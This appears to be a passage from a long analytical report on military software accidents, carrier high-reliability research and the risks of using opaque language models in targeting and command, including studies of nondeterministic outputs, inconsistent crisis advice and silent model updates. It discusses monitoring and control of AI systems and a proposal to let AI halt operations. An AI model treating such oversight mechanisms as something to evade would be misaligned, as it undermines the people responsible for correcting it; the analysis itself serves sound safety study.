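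Leaving the Patriot's known classification problem in place before the Tornado flew looks like the kind of avoidable mistake that Perrow excludes from system accidents. It was a design failure, because the equipment did what its specification required but the specification didn't suit the conditions. The loss of the F/A-18 is a stronger candidate for a system accident, because it took a combination of a false track, apparent confirmation, a new safety rule and an ambiguous order.

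The Army later added satellite radios and better classification software to Patriot, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Other weapons have the same problem. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many issues, some of them systemic.

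### A collision, two helicopters and an airlift

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned sharply and hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. According to Ding's *Machine Failing*, the captain had switched the steering system to its backup mode about an hour earlier. He had grown used to this mode, partly because he didn't understand some of the automated functions, but it removed built-in safeguards. It also let sailors at different stations take over the steering, and the crew lost track of which station controlled each propeller.

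The Navy first blamed the crew, who were exhausted and had little training on the system. But its investigators also learned that operators regularly disabled the touch screens to avoid turning the rudder by accident. When the Navy later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The Navy could have asked them before it bought the screens, so the accident was also a design failure.

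Software played a much smaller part in the accident of 14 April 1994, when American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. GAO (1997) later reviewed the Air Force's investigation. In his book *Friendly Fire*, the army officer Scott Snook blames "practical drift", the slow departure of local practice from written rules. The identification equipment mostly worked as set, but the helicopter crews and fighter pilots had come to use different identification codes and radio frequencies, which worked well enough until the two groups met.

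General-purpose models could speed up this kind of drift. A unit can change how it uses a model by rewriting a prompt, without an engineer or a purchase order, and neighbouring units may never find out.

*Machine Failing* also describes a case that went well. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the Air Force scheduled flights with a tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit. The tool began to fail because the airlift, which eventually reached 2,627 flights, needed more missions than it could handle. Within 12 hours the developers had made several repairs, testing them on a separate copy while liaison officers passed on what users needed. Ding attributes the quick recovery to Kessel Run's practice of revising software often with its users. At Dhahran, by contrast, the corrected program took ten days to arrive.

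The comparison makes Kessel Run look slightly better than it should, because a flight schedule can be delayed 12 hours, while a Patriot crew had one minute to act. Ding himself cautions that this was a single mission, that a mishap would have had different consequences, and that constant revision may not suit nuclear command.

### How the cases compare

| Case | What went wrong | Best label | Main doubt |
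|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | A clock error grew until the radar lost the Scud | Component failure | Two conversions interacted inside the program |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Local practices had drifted apart | System accident | Software played a small part |
| Tornado, 2003 | Broad criteria fitted a friendly aircraft | Design failure | Several other faults had to coincide |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A false track met a misunderstood order | System accident | The source of the track is uncertain |
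| USS McCain, 2017 | The crew lost track of who controlled what | Design failure | Fatigue and poor training contributed |
| Kabul, 2021 | A scheduling tool was overloaded, with no accident | Component failure | There were hours to repair it |

Narrow software can fail in every way listed in the table, so an accident involving a language model wouldn't by itself show that the model's generality was to blame. The Patriot accidents in both wars also happened when people used narrow software outside the conditions it was built for. Engineers designed the Patriot to run for a few hours against aircraft, but the battery at Dhahran ran for more than 100 hours against ballistic missiles. They designed its automatic logic for the edge of space, but the Army used it among thousands of friendly flights.

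With purpose-built software, someone could at least have compared the intended use with the actual one and noticed the gap. The intended use of a general-purpose model is much vaguer. Nobody designed it for a specific number of reports, so an officer who goes from giving it forty to giving it four hundred gets no warning that the old tests no longer apply. Commanders could set such limits themselves, for example by approving a model only for summaries of a certain length, and treat any use beyond them as untested.

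### What investigators could recover afterwards

GAO could explain the failure at Dhahran precisely because its staff could read the program. They examined the code for tracking and engagement, found the instructions that caused the error, and checked the Army's correction by redoing the key calculations. If a system used a general-purpose model, investigators could do this only for the ordinary software around the model, which handles permissions, searches and commands. They could find a mistaken search filter as easily as a bad clock conversion, but they could not trace a misreading inside the model to a line of code.

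Records of the Patriot's operation were sometimes poor. The system had no built-in recorder, and American commanders refused portable ones in 1991 because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis used them and found the drift. For the 2003 incidents, the Defense Science Board complained that it often had too little data to establish exact causes. A language model's use could be better documented, because a headquarters can store every prompt, retrieved document, command and answer as text, although this would only establish what went into the model and what came out.

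The clock error was also easy to reproduce, since anyone could calculate it for any number of hours of operation. Other faults in narrow systems were harder to reproduce. Postol called his account of the ghost missile a guess, and NORAD could not recreate its false alarm of 1979. A general-purpose model's answer may change from one run to the next, and its supplier may have replaced the version that gave it. But if the headquarters has kept the exact version and inputs, investigators can rerun a case a thousand times with one report removed and count how often the recommendation changes, which they can't do with a Patriot crew.

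Repairs to a general-purpose model are harder to check. After Dhahran, an engineer could calculate whether the new conversion was accurate enough for any running time. Retraining a model to correct one misreading may change its answers to unrelated questions, and testers can only sample those. Repairs to readable code can also go wrong, as when programmers put the better conversion in some places and missed others, but someone could go through the program and find the rest.

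### Why these accidents give no rate

Investigators wrote about these cases because something had gone badly wrong or, in Kabul, unusually well. Ding chose his cases to test a theory. We can't tell from any of them how often similar software worked without trouble, and nobody counted most of the close calls. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriots nearly fired on friendly aircraft in 1991, but nobody knows how many such incidents there were.

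The 2003 war comes closest to providing an accident rate, but the rate depends on the denominator. American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements and hit friendly aircraft in two, or 18 percent. Those two losses come to about 0.005 percent of the 41,000 coalition flights. Both figures are correct, so someone comparing the Patriot with a new system could make either system look safer by choosing which figure to use.

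Two events are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If such shootdowns happened independently at a constant rate, two in 41,000 flights would be consistent with a true rate from about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700, at the 95 percent confidence level. A general-purpose model could make these accidents ten times more common, and the resulting rate could still fall within that range.

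## Field studies of aircraft carriers, and what opaque AI would change

In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that seemed bound to have disasters but hardly ever did. Their studies of American aircraft carriers are the best-known evidence that people can keep complex, fast work safe. But the sailors they watched understood their equipment well, and staff who rely on a language model don't understand it that well.

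### Aboard the carriers

In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Karlene Roberts recalls that the project began with a one-day workshop on the carrier USS Carl Vinson. It also included people from air traffic control and a power company, which the group planned to study too. The researchers came to rely mainly on close observation because they soon found formal interviews and questionnaires of little use. Both require the person asking to already know roughly what goes on.

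For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts followed the aircraft carriers Carl Vinson and USS Enterprise, under four captains in all, through training in California and across the Pacific to the South China Sea. An officer told them to picture San Francisco Airport shrunk to one short, rocking runway, with planes landing and taking off at the same time and a crew of twenty-year-olds. About half the officers leave each year, and almost the whole crew changes about every forty months.

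The researchers call the carrier self-designing because nobody planned how it works. When jets and angled decks arrived after the Second World War, crews worked out new procedures at sea and wrote little down. Probably no single person in the Navy knew all the tasks. The Navy tried to introduce a computer system called ZOG on the Carl Vinson, but someone had to enter almost everything about the ship's operations, which the researchers thought was close to impossible. A language model that learns about a headquarters from its documents would have a similar problem, because the documents leave out much of how the work gets done.

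Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, argue that people can run a system none of them fully knows by picturing how everyone's work connects and adjusting their own part to what the joint task needs. A sailor parking an aircraft, for example, might leave room for the fuel crew that comes next. Weick and Roberts call this heedful interrelating and propose that errors become rarer as people do more of it. Staff can picture what a fuel crew will do next much more easily than what a language model will do with an unfamiliar report.

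### How far to trust the studies

Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, explains that the project's researchers deliberately chose organizations they already considered exceptionally reliable and never meant to test a large sample. Selecting cases this way makes it hard to tell which practices matter, because unreliable organizations might train just as constantly. Roberts concedes that most research in the field still does this.

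The 1987 article contains a few rough comparisons. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's workup, the period of training before a deployment. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the risks were visibly higher. The first crew of a new carrier couldn't arrange aircraft on the deck effectively, partly because someone had installed the model deck used for planning at right angles to the real one. Both cases suggest that time at sea matters, although the researchers judged the risk by eye.

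Dulac and colleagues object that the Navy had slack, because the researchers watched peacetime flights, which a captain could delay, divert or cancel without serious consequences. In war the carrier has to serve a larger operation, and its own safety may no longer come first. Dulac and colleagues also say that carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other hazardous activities. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* makes a more favorable comparison, between the 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and the 7 destroyed in 2015. But decks and landing aids also improved over those decades, so the drop isn't all due to the crews.

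Bourrier reports that Perrow accused the researchers of getting too close to the people they studied. They did publish in a Navy journal, thank the Navy as their "gracious host" and conclude that carriers need enough funding for time at sea, a conclusion that probably suited the Navy. The captain of the ship in the 1993 study later discussed the paper on the Talking About Organizations podcast, in the episode *With Special Guest U.S. Navy Rear Admiral Tom Mercer*. Still, Rochlin and colleagues warned that the Navy's "can-do" attitude makes officers reluctant to admit that a ship isn't ready. And it's hard to see how anyone could have learned unwritten practices from a distance.

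The studies are therefore good evidence of what careful crews do but weaker evidence of how much each practice helps. To judge whether a practice would work with a language model, we have to look at what the practice requires of the equipment.

### Training and turnover

Rochlin and colleagues describe a carrier as "one gigantic school" in which nearly everyone teaches and learns at the same time. A typical lieutenant commander tries to master his present job, train his juniors and prepare for his next post. The researchers even credit the high turnover with some of the ship's reliability, because newcomers question old habits and experienced sailors defend them, which keeps the crew from becoming complacent.

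This kind of training depends on equipment behaving the same way from month to month. If a supplier replaced a model every four months, a sailor on a forty-month tour would work with ten versions. It also depends on clear feedback. A pilot knows within seconds whether his hook has caught the cable, but an analyst who passes on a false summary may never find out. Constant training could still work despite both problems if instructors planted errors that they could later reveal, and repeated the exercise whenever the model changed, but it would then take up much more of a unit's time.

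Knowledge outlasts each crew in three main ways. Chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, spend many years in one line of work and move between similar ships. Officers bring experience from other carriers. Because people arrive and leave continuously, someone aboard can nearly always show a newcomer what to do. The researchers thought this experience so important that they expected the Soviet Navy to need several workups of two or three years each before its new carriers came close to Western ones.

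A chief's experience is useful on the next ship because the equipment there is much the same. Crews also changed their equipment and methods cautiously. They set the cables that catch landing aircraft by hand, logged radar data with grease pencils, and changed a proven method only after some unit had demonstrated and documented a better one. The Pentagon aims to deliver new commercial models within 30 days of release, which allows little time for that. Some lessons would still apply after a change of model, such as always looking for the time stamp on a sighting. Others could become dangerous, because a chief who has learned that a model is dependable on radio intercepts may pass on that advice after an update has made it false.

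Habits can also outlive their purpose. Roberts repeats a story, probably apocryphal, about an American artillery crew before the Second World War in which one man always stood to the side with his fist clenched. A veteran explained that the habit dated from when someone had to hold the horses. Instructions that staff wrote to correct one model's mistakes could similarly remain after that model is replaced, but they could still affect the new model's behavior because it may follow them.

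### Overlapping checks

Setting the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft, is the clearest example of checking on a carrier. Separate teams in different compartments set four engines by hand for the aircraft's weight and speed. People in two other places repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people may be listening. Experienced listeners notice departures from the routine without following every word.

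In April 1987 the Enterprise made its 250,000th arrested landing, which meant about a million settings. It had no recorded case of a wrong setting that cost an aircraft. This is an impressive record, though it doesn't show that the risk was zero. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the highest rate still consistent with that record at the 95 percent confidence level is roughly

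3 / *n* = 3 / 250,000 ≈ 1 in 83,000 landings

The researchers estimated about one serious error per million settings, based on experienced chiefs' guess that the whole fleet had made six or seven such errors in twenty years.

The checks work because a carrier lands a limited number of aircraft types and the listeners know what setting to expect for each, so they can hear when one is wrong. In the waterworks example, "a missile fuel truck" would sound normal to everyone in the room. To catch the error, the checkers would need to open the drone video and see the 58 percent confidence, or know the town.

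Separate teams can also fail from a common cause. If a language model supplied the wrong aircraft weight, all four teams could carefully set the same wrong number. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the seals off all three newly installed plugs. Rochlin and colleagues knew about this kind of risk and note that a mistake affecting all four teams' engines could come only from the control tower, which had further checks of its own. Overlapping checks can therefore compensate for an opaque component as long as someone checks against the original data, but adding more people who read the same summary would help very little.

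### Who decides, and who can stop the work

A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but the researchers found that officers planned flights mostly by arguing and negotiating, and needed a direct order only at a rare impasse. In emergencies authority shifted to the experts, and this shift is the high-reliability school's answer to Perrow.

For that to work, somebody has to understand the problem and colleagues have to know who it is. With a language model, this expertise is divided between the supplier's engineers, who know how they trained the model, and the unit's analysts, who know the operation. Neither group may be able to explain why the model labeled a water tanker a fuel truck. Knowledge of the subject still helps, because an officer who knows the waterworks can reject the label without understanding the model. But if the model answers every question fluently, people may come to treat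 it as the expert and fail to consult that officer.

Of the carriers' safety practices, the right to halt a landing would probably be least affected by opaque AI. A sailor can use it without explaining the fault, so it doesn't depend on anyone being able to inspect the equipment. Sailors of any rank are obliged to use it if they see danger. Flight Safety Australia quotes a captain of the Carl Vinson as saying, "Every person can save the boat." Superiors may criticize a sailor's judgment afterwards, but they won't punish him for being wrong, and they often praise him publicly if he was right.

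Someone who can stop an operation needs to see that something is wrong and, as Leveson and colleagues stressed, needs a safe alternative. Weick recalls from the carrier research that people who avoided accidents made sure they had an escape route before they started. A planned strike on a building often has one, because the building will still be there tomorrow. A headquarters could therefore let any clerk put such a target file on hold with little harm. An air-defence crew with a minute to act can't allow holds as freely. In both settings, nobody has a reason to object to an error that reads fluently, so staff would need some other warning sign, such as a claim with no source attached.

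People also have to use their right to speak up. APSF (2003), an American anaesthesia safety foundation, describes how two crew members on the submarine USS Greeneville failed to question their commanding officer, although their jobs required it. It says the boat lost its culture of reliability "in a matter of hours". Crew members may likewise stay silent about a model's answer once the captain has approved it.

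### Reporting mistakes

High-reliability theorists believe that a good organization wants to hear about every mistake, including harmless ones. The carriers didn't entirely meet this standard. Rochlin and colleagues mention in a footnote that a wrong arresting-gear setting was not reportable if someone corrected it, so nobody can tell from the records how many of these errors the checkers caught.

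People can only report mistakes they know about. A sailor who set the wrong weight can see the error on the dial, but an analyst who relied on a model's misreading has nothing similar to check, so willingness to own up won't be enough. One advantage of software is that a headquarters can automatically record every sentence people correct in a model's draft.

It can also estimate what they miss. Suppose two officers separately check the same hundred summaries. One finds 30 errors, the other finds 20, and 12 errors are on both lists. If the officers work independently and all errors are equally easy to find, the estimated total is

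30 × 20 / 12 = 50

Together they found 38 errors, so about 12 remain. If both tend to overlook the same plausible mistakes, the number remaining is higher. Reporting could work better around a language model than it did around the arresting gear, but only if the unit assigns people to look for errors that nobody has noticed.

### Making people and AI reliable together

In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the field's findings into five principles. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich applies them to AI. He argues that every AI system works inside a human organization, so for dangerous tasks the people and the AI must together form a high-reliability organization.

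| Principle | What people do | What AI should do, in Dietterich's view |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Study near misses and worry when nothing goes wrong | Monitor itself, the team and the surroundings for anomalies |
| Reluctance to simplify | Bring in people who will interpret events differently | Combine several diverse models |
| Sensitivity to operations | Keep a small group fully aware of the current situation | Behave in ways that people can understand and predict |
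| Commitment to resilience | Practise improvising after surprises | Help people revise plans as events unfold |
| Under-specified structures | Let problems reach whoever has the expertise | Recognize the limits of its own expertise and send problems to the right person |

Current language models can do some of this, such as flagging contradictions between sources or helping a staff rework a plan within minutes. Predictable behaviour is the hardest item, and Dietterich states it as a requirement without showing how to achieve it. A staff can learn through practice how a model tends to behave, but only for the kinds of questions the staff has tried and the version it has used.

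Dietterich also argues that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization can't be reliable. South Wales Police used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 people with outstanding warrants, but the system also raised 2,451 false alarms, 91.3 percent of all its alarms. He thinks careful officers could manage this by checking every alarm, but an officer whose body camera raised the same alarm during a gunfight couldn't check it. By this reasoning, a headquarters might safely use a model to plan next week's operations but would still have to keep it out of a ninety-second decision to fire.

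More controversially, Dietterich wants AI to watch the team for overconfidence and complacency, and to halt operations when it detects them. This would give software the same authority to stop operations as a sailor on deck, and it would be safe only where stopping is safe. If one model both drafted the targets and judged the team's alertness, its judgment of the team would not be an independent check on its targeting.

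Military organizations can adopt these practices, at least in part. Dietterich cites Paul Scharre's report that the Navy introduced them on its Aegis cruisers after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655. They didn't prevent every later mistake. In 2024 the Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, shot down an American jet. Nobody can tell from one incident whether there would have been more mistakes without these practices.

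### The 18th Airborne Corps

A more recent case shows soldiers adapting to software that keeps changing. Probasco and her team studied how the 18th Airborne Corps helped develop Maven through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. They interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. The exercises began with simple simulations and built up to units firing live rounds at practice targets.

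Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises, so soldiers soon learned whether a change had helped. Engineers from the companies sat beside the soldiers, taught them the system and noted what annoyed them. Another company tested the software continuously. Soldiers once noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall.

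Like the carrier crews, the soldiers trained constantly, noticed departures from what they expected and had the authority to stop using a tool. Their experience also weakens the claim that reliable work needs stable technology, because they kept up with software that changed every few months.

The algorithms, however, were mainly computer vision, which finds objects in images. When such software labels a bush as a tank, a soldier can see the error by looking at the image. He would have to read forty reports to find an omission in a language model's summary of them. The soldiers could switch off a failing algorithm because they could see its errors, which often isn't possible with a language model.

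Probasco also set out to explain how the army adopted the software so quickly, and she gives no rates of wrongly identified targets. The corps commander judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. Army leaders hope that units will eventually make a thousand good decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If a cell of twenty people shared the work evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision with nobody checking anyone else's work, or 36 seconds if two people examined every target. Rochlin and colleagues found a number of people in the carriers' combat centre who were "just watching", but a small cell working at that pace would have no one to spare for this.

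A corps can seat engineers next to its soldiers, but this arrangement may be hard to copy as Maven spreads. CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) notes the Pentagon's decision to make Maven a formal programme of record, which usually brings steadier funding. Even so, the system has more than 100,000 users, and most of them can't have an engineer beside them.

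### Trust as fit

Anthony Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, argues that armies ask the wrong question about generative AI when they ask whether a model is reliable. The question makes sense for what he calls puzzles, such as identifying a vehicle, because someone can eventually check the answer. It makes less sense for mysteries, such as what an enemy commander intends, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a false pattern.

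Pfaff would judge whether the whole group of people and machines fits its surroundings. Commanders would repeatedly check whether the group detects and presents the relevant information, produces plausible explanations that suit the situation, and revises them when events prove them wrong. They would also watch for drift. Pfaff compares the resulting trust to the trust we place in our senses, which are good enough to act on even though they sometimes mislead us.

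This suits a component that nobody can inspect, because it relies on results rather than on understanding how the model works. It also accounts for staff becoming less attentive. Pfaff cites John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. The carrier researchers similarly feared that stable routines breed carelessness. But Pfaff offers no measurements of fit, and much of what a model does in the decision chain is closer to a puzzle with a right answer, such as whether the truck carried water or fuel. The staff should still want to know how often the model gets such answers wrong.

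His account of learning also raises an old problem. He writes that predators don't have to catch everything they chase, only enough to survive. A headquarters that learned from its errors in this way would learn partly from wrongful strikes. Roberts writes that one mark of a high-reliability organization is that it refuses to learn its main task by ordinary trial and error, in case "the first error will be the last trial". A staff would have to get most of its feedback from exercises, where it can fail without killing anyone, and run them with the same version of the model that it takes to war.

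## Measurements of varying outputs and changing model versions

Researchers have measured two uncertainties that remain even when a staff rehearses with the same version of a model that it uses in war. The model may answer the same question differently in war than it did in rehearsal, and someone may have changed the model, or the software around it, without telling the staff.

### Random choice and rounding

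Nondeterminism, the property of giving different outputs to the same input on different occasions, is mostly deliberate in language models, because the program that picks each token usually draws it at random. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens. If the model gives token *i* the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

P(*i*) = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

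Suppose "fuel" scores 2, "water" scores 1 and no other word is plausible. The model outputs "fuel" 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 percent at 0.5. At zero the program picks the word with the highest score, so the answer should always be "fuel".

In practice it can still vary, because computers round. Many models calculate in a 16-bit format that, just above the number 1, can store only steps of about 0.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show what this does to the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, the total rounds up to the next step:

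(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 → 1.0078

If it starts with the 1, each small number is too small to reach the next step, and both vanish:

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 → 1

A model adds up billions of rounded numbers, so adding them in a different order can slightly change its token scores. When two tokens are nearly tied, that small change can alter which one ranks higher.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the changing order to the way servers process many users' requests together in batches. The software divides up the sums differently for large and small batches, and a user can't control how many other people are sending requests at that moment. The article rejects the common explanation that a chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable sequence, because the usual routines give identical results when they process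 identical batches.

He tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. He got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so this difference was harmless.

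He fixed this by rewriting the routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, after which all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix slowed the software down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. A later method, *LLM-42* (2026), adds the overhead only to requests that need a repeatable answer.

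Rounding affects the output more when a model reasons at length, because one changed word can change the rest of the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with sampling off on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. On a mathematics contest, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. For the two models that answer without long reasoning, it was under 2 points. The contest has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three answers, and on a larger test the same reasoning model varied by 1 point. Calculating with 32-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation.

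Two headquarters that share only a server can therefore alter each other's answers. This is a small example of what Perrow means by a shared component with hidden effects. The load would probably be heaviest in the first hours of a war, when batches may be very different from those in the last exercise. Answers can differ under load, but nobody has shown that they get worse.

### Repeatable and still unpredictable

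A program is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output, and predictable if someone can tell beforehand what a new input will produce. A gun program is both, but a language model with the batching problem fixed is only deterministic. It might always read "the tanker arrived at the depot" as a fuel delivery and "the tanker reached the depot" as a water delivery, even though the two sentences mean the same thing.

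Repeatability is most useful after an accident, when investigators want to replay a case exactly. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) gives exact replay and audit trails as reasons for wanting repeatability. The paper's remedy for a model that runs at different numerical precisions slows the model by less than 4 percent but doesn't guarantee identical outputs.

Repeatable answers can also hide a model's uncertainty. If a model gives "fuel" a probability of 51 percent and "water" 49 percent, turning sampling off makes it answer "fuel" every time. An officer who asks again to check gets the same answer and can't tell how close the two options were. With sampling on, ten answers would probably include both words. A headquarters might sensibly want a repeatable answer for its records and several sampled ones as a check.

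### The same crisis, asked again

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Aryan Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) measured how much a model's military advice varies. They gave five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a briefing on a crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and asked for advice to the president. Each model answered the identical prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1, giving 190 pairs of answers to compare. The researchers repeated this 20-answer test 20 times per model.

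To compare two answers they used BERTScore, which represents each token by numbers that reflect its meaning in context and matches it with the closest token in the other text. If *B* is the similarity of two answers, then

inconsistency = average of 1 − *B*(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) over all pairs

The scale runs from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. When the researchers calibrated it on ordinary texts, replacing words with synonyms scored 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37. They took 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference, and all five models' advice varied by that standard. In one pair of GPT-4 answers that scored 0.73, the first advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more personnel for now. The second recommended $200 million for automated defences and permission for crews to use flares and sound cannons. Both also recommended diplomacy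 through the United Nations.

The researchers then turned sampling off and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most models, the answers varied about as much as they had at a temperature of 0.2, and clearly less than at 1. The paper's abstract suggests a larger effect from rewording. Bigger changes, such as a different crisis or role for the model, had bigger effects, but some of those changes might justify different advice.

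All five models are now obsolete, and the study has no human baseline. Two experienced admirals might also have given the president different advice.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models with fixed options, which make disagreement easier to interpret. Its 76 escalation scenarios, each varied by country and wording, offered five choices from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model answered every prompt five times at a temperature of 1. All five answers agreed on 43 percent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24 percent of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option (nearly always a threat) in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

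The 43 percent may be less bad than it sounds. A model that gave its usual answer 85 percent of the time on every prompt would give the same answer all five times on only about 44 percent of prompts (0.85⁵). It would also give the same answer at least four times on more than 80 percent of prompts, but the real figure was 67 percent. The disagreement must therefore be concentrated in a group of prompts on which the models' answers are much more evenly split, and a second answer would be most informative on those prompts.

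The researchers also shuffled the order of the options on each run, which may have caused a little of the disagreement. This study also lacks a human baseline. A consistent model is not necessarily restrained. Gemini was the most consistent on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 percent of its answers.

### Changes behind one name

A silent version change is a change to a model or its surrounding software that users are not told about. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, made the problem widely known. In March 2023, GPT-4 distinguished prime numbers from composite ones with 84 percent accuracy. In June, the version offered under the same name was 51 percent accurate, about the same as random guessing. The older GPT-3.5 improved on the same task over the same period.

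A service can change without getting new weights. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts such changes by where in the system they occur, and most of these examples come from it. The Grok incidents come from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), and the retrieval example is invented.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten releases in nineteen months |
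| The system prompt (standing instructions that users don't see) | Users of X got a Grok model with altered instructions three times in 2025 |
| Filters | Microsoft's cloud adds a content filter to OpenAI models that OpenAI's own service lacks |
| Retrieval data | Someone updates the list of protected sites, and the answer about the waterworks changes |
| Serving software | Two hosts offer the same model, but only one discloses its numerical precision |

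Some version changes were public. DeepSeek listed its releases, but any program that called the model by its general name received the new version without the customer choosing it.

Abraham and Bucknall scored the public policies of nine model providers. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, and five explain how to stay on one. Only two publish a list of which version each general name currently points to. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering them is the one described in its safety report. Such verification is technically possible, because the hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code computed from its contents. One researcher did the scoring from public documents, and a military customer may get more by contract.

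Outsiders can also watch for changes. For more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each an address where a company serves one model. They recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply, which usually shift when anything in the system changes. At six of the providers, they flagged 36 likely changes in a combined 31 years of tracking, or slightly more than one per endpoint per year. The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint. However, it can't distinguish retraining from new chips, and only about a quarter of the endpoints on one large gateway provide the probabilities it needs.

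Changes in behaviour are harder to establish than changes in probabilities. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, although the model's name was the same. The same review notes that in the 2023 study, an unchanged version gave a different answer in 2.8 or 7.0 percent of cases when the researchers asked again. Anyone who compares a model's behaviour in March and June has to subtract that noise first.

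Some of this should matter less on classified networks. A supplier can't easily replace the weights of a model that runs on isolated military servers, because someone has to deliver and install the new version. But the unit's contractors can still change the system prompt, filters or search software, and the intelligence the model retrieves changes every hour.

Software built for a narrow task also changes, but its designers can list the outputs an update might affect. With a general-purpose model, an update to how it summarizes intercepts could also change how it reads grid references. A unit that uses the model only to read grid references would have no reason to expect this from the release notes.

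### A new model every month

The Department of War's stated policy is to change its models quickly. Its January 2026 strategy makes the 30-day deadline for new models a primary criterion for buying them, on the grounds that troops can't work with models that are "months or years old". The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not fixed by law.

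In May, the department then expanded from one AI vendor to eight on its most highly classified networks. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 8 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026) lists the eight as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some already had contracts and others were still settling the details. Microsoft and Amazon also host other companies' models, so the same model could reach the military through two hosts with different filters and behave differently on each.

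Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation staff or facilities to match the 30-day rule. They also think rushing the tests defeats the rule's purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and then work around it.

The rule is defensible because a newer model may make fewer mistakes, and keeping the old one means keeping its known faults. At Dhahran, the corrected software arrived a day too late. But the 30 days run from public release, whether or not the new model fixes anything a particular headquarters needs.

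The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify" a system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It doesn't define "materially". Abraham and Bucknall criticize similar wording in civilian rules because it sets no threshold, so a supplier could honestly regard a new filter as too minor to report. The memorandum also orders faster adoption of models from several vendors and gives agencies 120 days to submit standard test methods for review.

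### Thirty thousand trials

How much testing a monthly model needs depends on how rare its failures have to be. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

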